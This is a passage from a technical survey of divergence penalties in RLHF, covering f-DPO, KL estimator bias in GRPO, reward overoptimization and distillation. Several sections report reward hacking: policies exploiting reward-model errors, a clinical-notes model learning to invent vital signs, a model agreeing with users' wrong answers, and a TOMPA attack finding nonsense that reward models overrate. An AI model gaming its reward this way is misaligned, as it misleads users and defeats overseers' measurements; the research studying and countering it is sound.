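Let u = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which the policy has raised or lowered a response's probability. The best policy maximizes J_f subject to two constraints: probabilities sum to one, and none is negative. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

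r(y) − β f′(u) − λ + μ(y) = 0.

The multiplier λ enforces the sum and is the same for every response to a prompt. The multiplier μ(y) enforces non-negativity, and it is zero for any response with positive probability. If every response has positive probability, μ drops out and

π*(y) = π_ref(y) (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β).

For reverse KL, (f′)⁻¹ is an exponential, so λ only contributes the constant factor 1/Z. For most other divergences, λ stays inside (f′)⁻¹, and a numerical search has to find the value that makes the probabilities sum to one.

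If f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, every response that the reference can produce keeps nonzero probability. The penalty then falls infinitely fast as a response's probability rises from zero, so no finite reward difference can make zero probability optimal. Reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon meet this condition. The slope for chi-squared is only −2 at zero, so a response with a low enough reward gets exactly zero probability.

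For a forward-KL penalty, f′(u) = −1/u and the target is

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

with λ above the highest reward. For a chi-squared penalty, the target is π_ref(y) times 1 + (r(y) − λ)/(2β), or zero if that factor is negative.

The table applies these formulas to the running example, with a reference policy of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The last column is for a different prompt, on which the reference policy succeeds 1 percent of the time.

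| Penalty | Target (A, B, C) at β = 0.5 | Probability of C at β = 0.1 | Success rate on the hard prompt at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | (0.657, 0.328, 0.015) | 0.000005 | 7% |
| Forward KL | (0.644, 0.322, 0.034) | 0.009 | 51% |
| Chi-squared | (0.66, 0.33, 0.01) | 0 | 2% |

At β = 0.5, the three penalties give almost the same target probabilities for A, B and C. The targets differ more in the tails. As the penalty weakens, the probability of wrong answers falls exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL, but only in proportion to β under forward KL. Chi-squared gives C zero probability once β falls to 0.45.

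The difference is larger on the hard prompt. Raising the success rate from 1 to 51 percent adds 0.5 to the expected reward. The penalty for that change, including the factor β, is 0.33 with forward KL, 0.83 with reverse KL and 12.6 with chi-squared. Forward KL mainly penalizes taking probability away from the reference's common responses, and the penalty for halving their probability is fairly small. Reverse KL and chi-squared heavily penalize making a rare response 51 times as likely.

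Like reverse KL, the other two penalties leave A twice as likely as B, because π*/π_ref depends only on the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that switching to a forward-KL penalty therefore does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one.

They also show that a forward-KL penalty can favor responses outside the reference's support. Suppose a fourth response, D, has zero probability under the reference. A reverse-KL penalty would exclude it, but under a forward-KL penalty with β = 0.5, D enters the target if its reward exceeds 1.47, the value of λ without D. With a reward of 2, D gets 52.5 percent of the probability.

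### A forward-KL penalty is not a forward-KL fit

Since a reverse-KL penalty makes training a reverse-KL fit to the target, it is tempting to assume that a forward-KL penalty makes it a forward-KL fit. The gradient shows otherwise. For a softmax policy, the objective with a forward-KL penalty changes with the score of response j at the rate

π_j(r_j − r̄) + β(π_ref,j − π_j),

where r̄ is the policy's mean reward. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, and the second pulls the policy toward the reference. A forward-KL fit to a fixed target h would instead move the score in proportion to h_j − π_j. Making the two match, with β as the constant of proportionality, requires

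h_j = π_ref,j + π_j(r_j − r̄)/β.

This "target" changes whenever the policy changes, unless all rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, for arbitrary rewards, no target independent of the policy gives a matching forward-KL gradient.

The reward term still contains the factor π_j, so rare successes remain slow to learn. On the hard prompt above, the first updates toward the target's 51 percent success rate are weak.

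The objective does still measure a distance to its own target. When every response has positive probability, substituting r = λ + β f′(u*) into J_f gives

J_f(π*) − J_f(π) = β Σ π_ref [f(u) − f(u*) − f′(u*)(u − u*)],

where u* = π*/π_ref. For reverse KL, the right side reduces to β KL(π || π*). For forward KL, it becomes β E_ref[π/π* − 1 − log(π/π*)], which is not a KL divergence in either direction.

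### f-DPO

DPO needs no separate reward model because the optimal policy reveals the reward. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extend this idea to other penalties. Solving the optimality condition for the reward gives

r(y) = β f′(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices, sets the probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l at σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)). The unknown λ cancels in this difference, which leaves the f-DPO loss:

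−log σ(β f′(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β f′(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

With f(u) = u log u, this is ordinary DPO. The method works for reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergences between the two KLs. It fails for chi-squared and total variation because the optimal policy can give a response zero probability, and the response's reward then can't be recovered from the policy. In the running example with a chi-squared penalty and β = 0.4, C has zero probability whether its reward is 0 or −5.

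f-DPO and f-PO, from the previous section, generalize different parts of DPO. f-DPO changes the penalty on the policy, while f-PO changes how the policy's implied preferences fit the labels. DPO is the reverse-KL case of f-DPO and the forward-KL case of f-PO.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured accuracy on preferences and the diversity of 25 responses per prompt. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are unique. In their notation, α = 0 gives reverse KL and α = 1 gives forward KL, the opposite of α-DPG's convention.

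| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Reverse KL gave the highest accuracy and the least diversity. In an earlier test, where GPT-2-large was trained to write positive film reviews, reverse KL also gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest. Despite the reverse-KL model's higher accuracy, GPT-4 preferred the Jensen–Shannon model's answers to the open-ended questions of MT-Bench.

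Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to mode-seeking and mass-covering, but it could also arise because each penalty defines a different target, as derived above. The forward-KL model was also only four points better than guessing, so it may have stayed diverse because it learned little about the preferences. This is plausible because, with β = 0.1, raising a preferred response above its reference probability can add at most 0.1 to the difference in implied rewards, whereas under DPO every tenfold increase adds 0.23. Comparing curves of accuracy against diversity over many values of β would be fairer than comparing one model per penalty.

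They also tried these penalties in PPO, with less success. When they subtracted a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon term from each response's reward, training became unstable. If the reference probability is 100 times the policy's, a single sample contributes −4.6 to a reverse-KL estimate but 460 to a forward-KL estimate. PPO's value network, which predicts future rewards, has trouble learning from such large numbers. Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss worked better.

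### Regret bounds for other penalties

Theory gives some guidance on how much preference data each penalty needs. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes online training, in which the learner repeatedly generates two responses, observes which one a judge prefers, and updates its reward estimate and policy. Regret is the total shortfall in J_f relative to the optimal policy over all rounds.

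Their first algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain responses, which encourages the policy to try them. Its regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. Their second algorithm samples more often where a small error in the reward would change the optimal policy most. With high probability, its final shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T once there is enough data. Aminian and colleagues had earlier obtained a 1/T rate for reverse KL but only 1/√T for forward KL.

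The results require strong assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the true reward must belong to a known, finite set of candidates. The reference must give every response positive probability, and f′ must be invertible and undefined at zero, which excludes pure chi-squared. The first algorithm also assumes the learner can move straight to the optimal policy for its current reward estimate, which no language model can do exactly.

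The choice of f affects the regret bound through a constant, the largest value of h′/h, where h is the inverse of f′. This ratio measures the relative change in a response's probability for a given small change in the estimated reward. For reverse KL, the ratio is always 1. For forward KL, it equals π*/π_ref, which reaches 51 on the hard prompt above. For a mixture of chi-squared and reverse KL, it equals 1/(1 + 2π*/π_ref), which is always below 1.

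In simulations with ten possible actions and a linear reward, the mixed chi-squared penalty and the sum of forward and reverse KL both led to smaller shortfalls than reverse KL. But each penalty's shortfall is measured against a different objective, so a smaller one does not necessarily mean a better model. The mixed penalty is mainly used against reward overoptimization, the subject of the next section.

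### Estimating the KL penalty

Training code estimates the KL penalty from samples, usually with one of three estimators from a blog post by John Schulman. For a response y sampled from the policy, let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y). Then

k1 = −log ρ,

k2 = ½(log ρ)²,

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

The average of k1 is KL(π || π_ref) by definition. The average of k3 is the same, because ρ averages to 1 under the policy. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it usually varies less from sample to sample. The average of k2 is close to the KL only when the policies are similar.

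An unbiased estimate of the KL can still give a biased gradient. Changing the policy changes both the value of the estimate for a given response and the probability of sampling that response. For any estimator k, the full gradient therefore has two parts:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇log π].

If a programmer adds k to the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first part, because it treats the samples as fixed. If the programmer subtracts k from the reward, the policy gradient supplies only the second part. SFT avoids this problem because its samples come from a dataset that does not depend on the policy.

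Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the first part for each estimator. For k1 it is E_π[∇log π], which is always zero, so k1 in the loss adds noise and no penalty. For k2 it is exactly the gradient of KL(π || π_ref), even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself. For k3 it is

E_π[−ρ ∇log π] = −E_ref[∇log π] = ∇KL(π_ref || π).

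The k3 estimator estimates reverse KL, but using it as a loss term gives the gradient of a forward-KL penalty. The published GRPO loss uses k3 this way.

The table shows the average gradients when the reference is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the policy has drifted to (0.9, 0.09, 0.01). A useful penalty should have a positive gradient for A, which lowers its score, and negative ones for B and C.

| Estimator and placement | A | B | C |
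|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | 0.155 | −0.129 | −0.025 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.300 | −0.210 | −0.090 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.145 | 0.081 | 0.065 |

The first row is the correct gradient for a reverse-KL penalty. The last row has the wrong signs, so it drives the policy further from the reference. The policy now writes C at a tenth of its reference rate, so C should get a bonus, and k1 gives it one of 2.3. But k3 is never negative, so it imposes a penalty of 6.7 and makes C rarer still. On average, k3 in the reward gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. The two gradients almost cancel near the reference, but the forward-KL gradient can dominate further away.

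### Experiments with the estimators

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a problem with 100 possible responses. With k3 in the loss, the policy converged to β π_ref/(λ − r), the target of a forward-KL penalty, instead of the reward-tilted policy.

When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, the k3 loss and the correct gradient reached similar rewards at the same KL from the reference. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal. When they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the 8-billion-parameter one, which began much further from its target, the correct gradient reduced the reverse KL but the k3 loss made little progress.

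Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with β from 0.05 to 1. The results mostly follow the table above. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. With k1 in the loss, several runs became unstable, and the stable ones performed much like runs without a penalty. With k3 in the reward, every run collapsed partly or completely.

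Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward produced better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen was 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college science questions, a subject outside the training data. For Llama, the improvements were 16 and 4 percent. Using either estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, also produced better results than k3 in the loss.

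These comparisons hold β fixed, but the two penalties can still differ in strength. In the table, the k3 loss pulls A back about twice as hard as the correct gradient. Larger values of β lowered scores in these experiments, so k3 may have done worse partly because it was the stronger penalty. Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal KL and found little difference, although they used a much smaller β. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and forward KL during training, and concluded that neither directly explained the gap.

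Either stable kind of penalty helped more clearly in asynchronous training, where the policy learns from responses generated by older versions of itself. Training Qwen3-4B this way was unstable without a penalty, and k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss each stabilized it. None of the four options gives an unbiased gradient in this setting.

Language-model code usually applies k3 token by token to text the policy wrote, whereas KL(π_ref || π) over whole responses averages over text from the reference. So even k3 in the loss is not exactly a forward-KL penalty on whole responses, and the formula β π_ref/(λ − r) is exact only for a single choice, such as the 100-response problem. For long responses, the formula is at best a rough guide.

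### Conflicting names

Tang and Munos and GX-Chen and colleagues use opposite names for KL(π_ref || π) when they describe the penalty in GRPO's code. Tang and Munos write that the code incidentally minimizes "reverse-KL", while GX-Chen and colleagues write that it may have incidentally estimated forward KL. Tang and Munos treat KL(π || π_ref) as the standard divergence and call the swapped version "reverse", but most other authors, including Shah and colleagues, call it "forward".

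*CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses "forward KL" for another penalty, KL(π_old || π), where π_old is the recent version of the policy that generated the samples. These samples do not depend on the policy being updated, so differentiating an unbiased estimate gives the right gradient here. *CPGD* still avoids k3, because its probability ratio can become very large, and uses an estimator that caps the ratio.

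Tang and Munos call the k3 loss a bug because it does not optimize the objective its users write down. A developer who wants a forward-KL penalty could still use it. One who wants the reward-tilted policy as the target can subtract k1 from the reward. Shah and colleagues list this option for the open-source training libraries VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL.

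## Does a reverse-KL penalty protect against reward overoptimization?

A reverse-KL penalty can stop training before true quality starts to fall, but there is little evidence that it makes the policy better at a given distance from the reference. The penalty also increases very little when a rare response becomes much more common, which is a serious weakness if the reward model greatly overrates that response.

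Developers had good reason to expect a reverse-KL penalty to protect against reward overoptimization, in which the measured (proxy) reward rises while true quality stalls or falls. A reward model learns from comparisons of responses generated by the reference policy or a similar model, so it is most accurate on responses of that kind. As RL changes the policy, its responses become unlike any in the comparisons, and training favors the ones whose scores are too high, which causes overoptimization. A policy that stays close to the reference should keep producing responses that the reward model scores reliably.

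### Quality against distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested this with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences. They optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using PPO or best-of-n selection, and measured true quality with the gold model's scores. Gold scores rose at first and then fell, while proxy scores kept rising.

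With d = √KL(π || π_ref), the gold reward R followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d),

RL: R = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at d = a/(2b) and d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the gold reward for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher.

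Random error in the reward model does not necessarily lower true quality. Selecting for a noisy score also selects for luck, so true quality improves less than the proxy score does, but it keeps improving if the noise is normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality mainly to the reward model's errors on responses unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

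Most of these RL runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy earned more proxy reward at a given KL, but no more gold reward. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as early stopping would. Theory helps explain this result, since the reward-tilted target policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the reference, but not necessarily the highest gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slowed the policy's drift even without a penalty.

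A KL divergence that is safe for one method may be unsafe for another. RL needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve and to overoptimize, although the two methods looked more similar when plotted against proxy reward instead of KL.

DPO and similar methods also overoptimize, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured quality by GPT-4 win rates. The RL formula above fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d did about as well. They also tried correcting for length, since these methods tend to favor long responses. The correction changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

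The initial square-root shape has a simple explanation. Suppose rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy, with standard deviation σ. Tilting by exp(r/β) then raises the mean reward by σ²/β, at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). This assumes that the learner knows the true reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much of the gain survives when the learner has only M comparisons. In their model, the true gain is at most

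σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL budget and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra KL cannot raise the ceiling. Because of the logarithm, ten times as much preference data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues then repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), although log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted stored responses instead of training policies, so the experiment leaves out any effects of RL itself. Their bound gives only an upper limit on the gain and does not explain why quality falls after the peak.

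### A rare response with a huge reward

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain worthless response with probability 0.000001. The reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 1,000 and gives every other response 0. Raising its probability to 1 percent, and scaling down everything else in proportion, costs

0.01 log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

of reverse KL, and adds about 10 to the expected proxy reward. With β = 1, the RL objective rises by 9.9. The optimum goes much further, since the reward-tilted policy writes the worthless response more than half the time for any β below 72.

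The penalty is small because reverse KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. The response becomes 10,000 times as likely, but its probability under the policy is still only 1 percent, so it adds about 0.01 × ln(10,000) ≈ 0.09 to the reverse KL. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, so the same change adds about 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. The table compares this exploit with an ordinary improvement, in which the probability of a good response rises from 50 to 90 percent.

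| Change in probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless response, 0.000001 to 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Good response, 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The reverse-KL penalty is more than four times as large for the ordinary improvement as for the exploit, so a larger β suppresses useful changes along with harmful ones. A forward-KL penalty makes the problem worse, while a chi-squared penalty is over 150 times as large for the exploit as for the improvement.

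RL may never sample a response this rare. But a long training run can sample a million responses, and a reward model may overrate many different ones.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a theorem that generalizes this kind of example. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Let F(t) be the probability that a response from the reference policy has a proxy reward above t. The reward has a heavy tail if F(t) shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0. If the reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any target reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

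The proof raises the total probability of rewards above t to k/t, for some constant k. Because those rewards all exceed t, the mean rises by at least about k. The KL is at most about (k/t) log(1/F(t)). With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t increases.

For example, if k = 10 and F(t) = 1/t³, the construction raises the mean reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats when t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats when t = 1,000,000. If F(t) = e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the same construction raises the mean by about 10, with a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

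If true quality has a light tail, a policy with near-zero KL divergence from the reference policy must have almost the same average quality. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while quality does not improve. This result holds even if the reward model's errors depend on quality. It applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text.

The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. A heavy-tailed reward also makes Z, the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), infinite for every β, so the reward-tilted policy usually described as the target of training does not exist.

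Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, one based on Pythia-1.4B and the other Starling-7B-alpha. The Pythia model's rewards for random text were approximately normal, as were Starling's rewards for text written by Llama-7B-chat. Starling's rewards for random text were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 above the average for ordinary text, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. Using it in 1 percent of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by about 0.02. Their search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it could have missed exploits that raise the reward much more for the same divergence.

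A bounded or light-tailed reward rules out the theorem's catastrophic outcome. If quality V and error X are also independent, the exponential tilt splits into two factors, exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) exp(X/β). Optimizing the proxy V + X then increases quality as much as optimizing quality directly, as long as the normalizing constant Z is finite.

In practice, errors probably depend on quality. Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except when quality lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy rewards then come almost entirely from this middle range, so selecting for them can never push average quality much above 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection still favors the top of the middle range, which makes it 1. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues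 saw quality fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

A policy can also overoptimize a bounded reward, which has no extreme values. Suppose an automatic checker gives 1 to correct responses and, by mistake, to one worthless response that the reference model writes with probability 0.000001. If the reference model's correct responses have a total probability of 1 percent, tilting keeps them 10,000 times as common as the worthless one. But if the reference model never solves the problem, only the worthless response gets a reward. With β = 0.05, the reward-tilted policy then writes it 99.8 percent of the time.

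Capping a learned reward can introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses once its reward has reached the cap.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Chi-squared measures how far a reward model's accuracy on the reference policy's responses carries over to another policy. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y, and let u = π/π_ref. The policy's average error is the reference's average with each response weighted by u, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

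E_π[|e|] = E_ref[u |e|] ≤ √(1 + χ²(π || π_ref)) × √(E_ref[e²]).

In the rare-response example, the mean squared error under the reference is 0.000001 × 1,000² = 1. The inequality limits the new policy's average error to √101, or about 10.05. The actual average is 10, even though the reverse KL is only 0.08.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a similar inequality for differences in reward and build a training method, χPO, around it. The method changes one line of DPO. Where DPO's implied reward for a response is β log u, χPO uses

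β(u + log u).

The expression in brackets is f′ for a penalty that adds half the chi-squared divergence to reverse KL. (Huang and colleagues include the half in their definition of chi-squared.) The KL term keeps every response's probability above zero, as f-DPO requires. χPO also clips the difference between the two implied rewards.

The new term matters most for responses that have become much more likely. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the mixed penalty makes no response more than about 9 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Under a reverse-KL penalty with the same β, a response can become up to 22,000 times as likely.

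χPO's theoretical guarantee depends on coverage, meaning how often the reference policy writes the responses that another policy would write. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coverage coefficient, E_π[π/π_ref], which equals 1 + χ² and is lower when coverage is better. For a policy that always writes the same response, the coefficient is 2 if the reference writes that response half the time, and a million if the reference writes it one time in a million. With n comparisons and a suitable β, χPO falls short of any chosen policy by at most a constant times √(that policy's coverage coefficient/n). Poor coverage of other policies doesn't weaken this guarantee. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

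The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the language model can represent the optimal policy for the mixed penalty, and that implied rewards are bounded. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best β also depends on the coverage coefficient of the policy one wants to match, which is unknown in practice. A fixed β chosen without knowing it gives a weaker guarantee, with an error bound proportional to the coefficient instead of its square root.

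Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The first has a reward of 0.5, and the reference model produces it half the time. Two are rare, each with probability 1/(2n), and one of these has a reward of 1 while the other has a reward of 0. The fourth is common and also has a reward of 0. The learner is given everything except which rare response has the reward of 1.

In about one in seven datasets of n = 1,000 comparisons, neither rare response appears, so the learner has to guess. If it guesses wrong and β is 0.05, DPO's policy produces the worthless rare response 96 percent of the time, while χPO's policy produces it 0.5 percent of the time and the decent response 99 percent of the time. Raising β to 0.15 would prevent DPO's failure in this example, but Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that no choice of β always works.

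χPO was tested by training Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO was much less sensitive to a small β or to long training, but it did not avoid overoptimization completely. At β = 0.05, its win rate fell by eight points between the second and fourth epochs. The best χPO and DPO results were within their margins of error. At equal β, χPO also has a stronger penalty, because it adds a chi-squared term to the KL term that DPO already has. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is safer when β is badly chosen, but not that it produces a better model when both methods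 are well tuned.

### Rényi penalties

The Rényi divergence offers a range of penalties between reverse KL and much stricter ones. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α(π || π_ref) = log E_ref[u^α] / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), so the penalty is 4.6 nats for the rare-response exploit and 0.5 for the ordinary improvement. Higher orders put more weight on the largest probability ratios.

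Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the policy with the highest proxy reward under a limit on this divergence. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring responses, the optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) × max(r(y) − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1)),

where the threshold t depends on the limit. Responses that score below t get zero probability. Above t, a response's weight grows as a power of its reward, whereas a reverse-KL penalty makes it grow exponentially. At α = 2, a response that scores 1,000 above the threshold gets 1,000 times the weight of one that scores 1 above it. Under reverse KL with β = 1, the factor would be e⁹⁹⁹. Zhang and colleagues credit the cutoff with limiting extreme rewards, but the cutoff removes only low-scoring responses. The slower growth above it is what limits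 the effect of the high ones.

A limit on the Rényi divergence provably limits the increase in mean proxy reward, even for some heavy-tailed rewards. The proof covers tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to a change of scale, which excludes power laws such as 1/t³. The bound applies only to proxy reward, so a policy can satisfy it and still get worse on the true reward.

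To test the penalties, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. They gave the proxy rewards heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. Gold reward rose and then collapsed with reverse KL, but usually rose and leveled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

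In a second experiment, the heavy tails came from the reward model's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues used an attack called TOMPA, which trains a policy to find token sequences that receive high rewards even if they are nonsense. With a reverse-KL penalty, scores from the attacked reward model kept rising, while scores from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both sets of scores rose and then began to level off.

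Both experiments used β = 1 for every penalty. Because the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, the higher-order penalties were stronger at any given policy. Some of their advantage may therefore come from this extra strength, which a larger β on a lower-order penalty would also provide.

### Distance and true quality

A divergence penalty depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to responses. Raising a response's probability from 50 percent under the reference to 90 percent gives a reverse KL of 0.37 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 0.64, whether the response is honest or flattering. If human raters prefer the flattering one, the reward model can learn that error from common, well-covered responses, and no divergence penalty will distinguish that error from a real improvement. A stronger penalty preserves more of the reference policy's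 behavior, both good and bad.

Chi-squared can indicate how far from the reference to trust a reward model, but only if someone has measured the reward model's errors on responses from the reference. Even then, a sample may miss the rare responses that matter. In the earlier example, the mean squared error of 1 comes entirely from a response that appears once in a million. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss it, and the reward model would look perfect.

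Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, therefore change which responses get expert labels and leave the KL penalty alone. They start with a cheap judge, such as a language model with a scoring rubric. They collect a small number of expert labels, use them to correct the judge, and then optimize the policy against the corrected judge. Let h be the true reward, r the corrected one, and q the distribution from which they draw responses to label. They prove that the trained policy's shortfall on the true RL objective is at most

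(1/(2β)) × (largest ratio of policy probability to q) × Var_q(h − r).

The ratio covers every reward-tilted policy on the path from r to h. It becomes very large if training could make a response common that q almost never samples. Sampling from the starting model therefore works badly when the judge overrates responses that model rarely produces.

Their method, envelope sampling, starts with all rewards within a certain distance of the judge's scores. It samples each response in proportion to the highest probability it could get from optimizing any one of those rewards, which minimizes the largest possible ratio. In practice, they first optimize a policy against the uncorrected judge, then sample from that policy and keep its less likely responses more often. The theory assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which users usually can't verify.

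In a simplified case, K bad responses share a total probability of ε under the starting model, and each label corrects the judge on only one response. Sampling from the starting model then takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels to find nearly all the bad responses. Envelope sampling takes only about K log K, and no other sampling distribution can do substantially better.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on clinical notes that Qwen3-4B wrote from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs. They used eight labeled notes to revise the judge's rubric, then trained the model with DPO. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs was 1.6 percent before training. It rose to 19.8 percent when the labeled notes came from the starting model, and fell to 1.0 percent when they came from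 envelope sampling. A stronger language model, standing in for physicians, gave the notes an average rating of 0.651 before training, 0.563 after training with labeled notes from the starting model, and 0.658 after training with those from envelope sampling. Envelope sampling thus prevented most of the harm but improved only slightly on the starting model.

A second test used trivia questions in which the user first suggests a wrong answer, with a judge that rewards agreement. The researchers calculated the reward-tilted policy exactly, so optimization could not affect the comparison. The starting model gave the wrong answer 3.1 percent of the time, and optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7 percent. Under the same form of KL penalty, correcting the judge with 256 labels on the starting model's own answers left the error rate above 33 percent, while using 256 labels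 from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1 percent.

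## Does divergence or sampling matter more when a model learns from a teacher?

The direction of the divergence affects how varied the student's output is more than sampling does. In recent distillation experiments, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model wrote the training text. Reverse KL gave higher accuracy in some experiments and forward KL in others. In one large comparison, the source of the text affected accuracy more than the direction did once the training responses were long.

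### The two-by-two design

In distillation, the teacher supplies next-token probabilities for any text. Researchers can therefore hold the target fixed while varying the KL direction and the source of the text separately, as long as they compare the teacher and student token by token.

| | Teacher writes the text | Student writes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | SFT with the teacher's full probabilities as labels | Imitation with corrections, as in DAgger |
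| Reverse KL | Similar to offline RL | The usual form of on-policy distillation |

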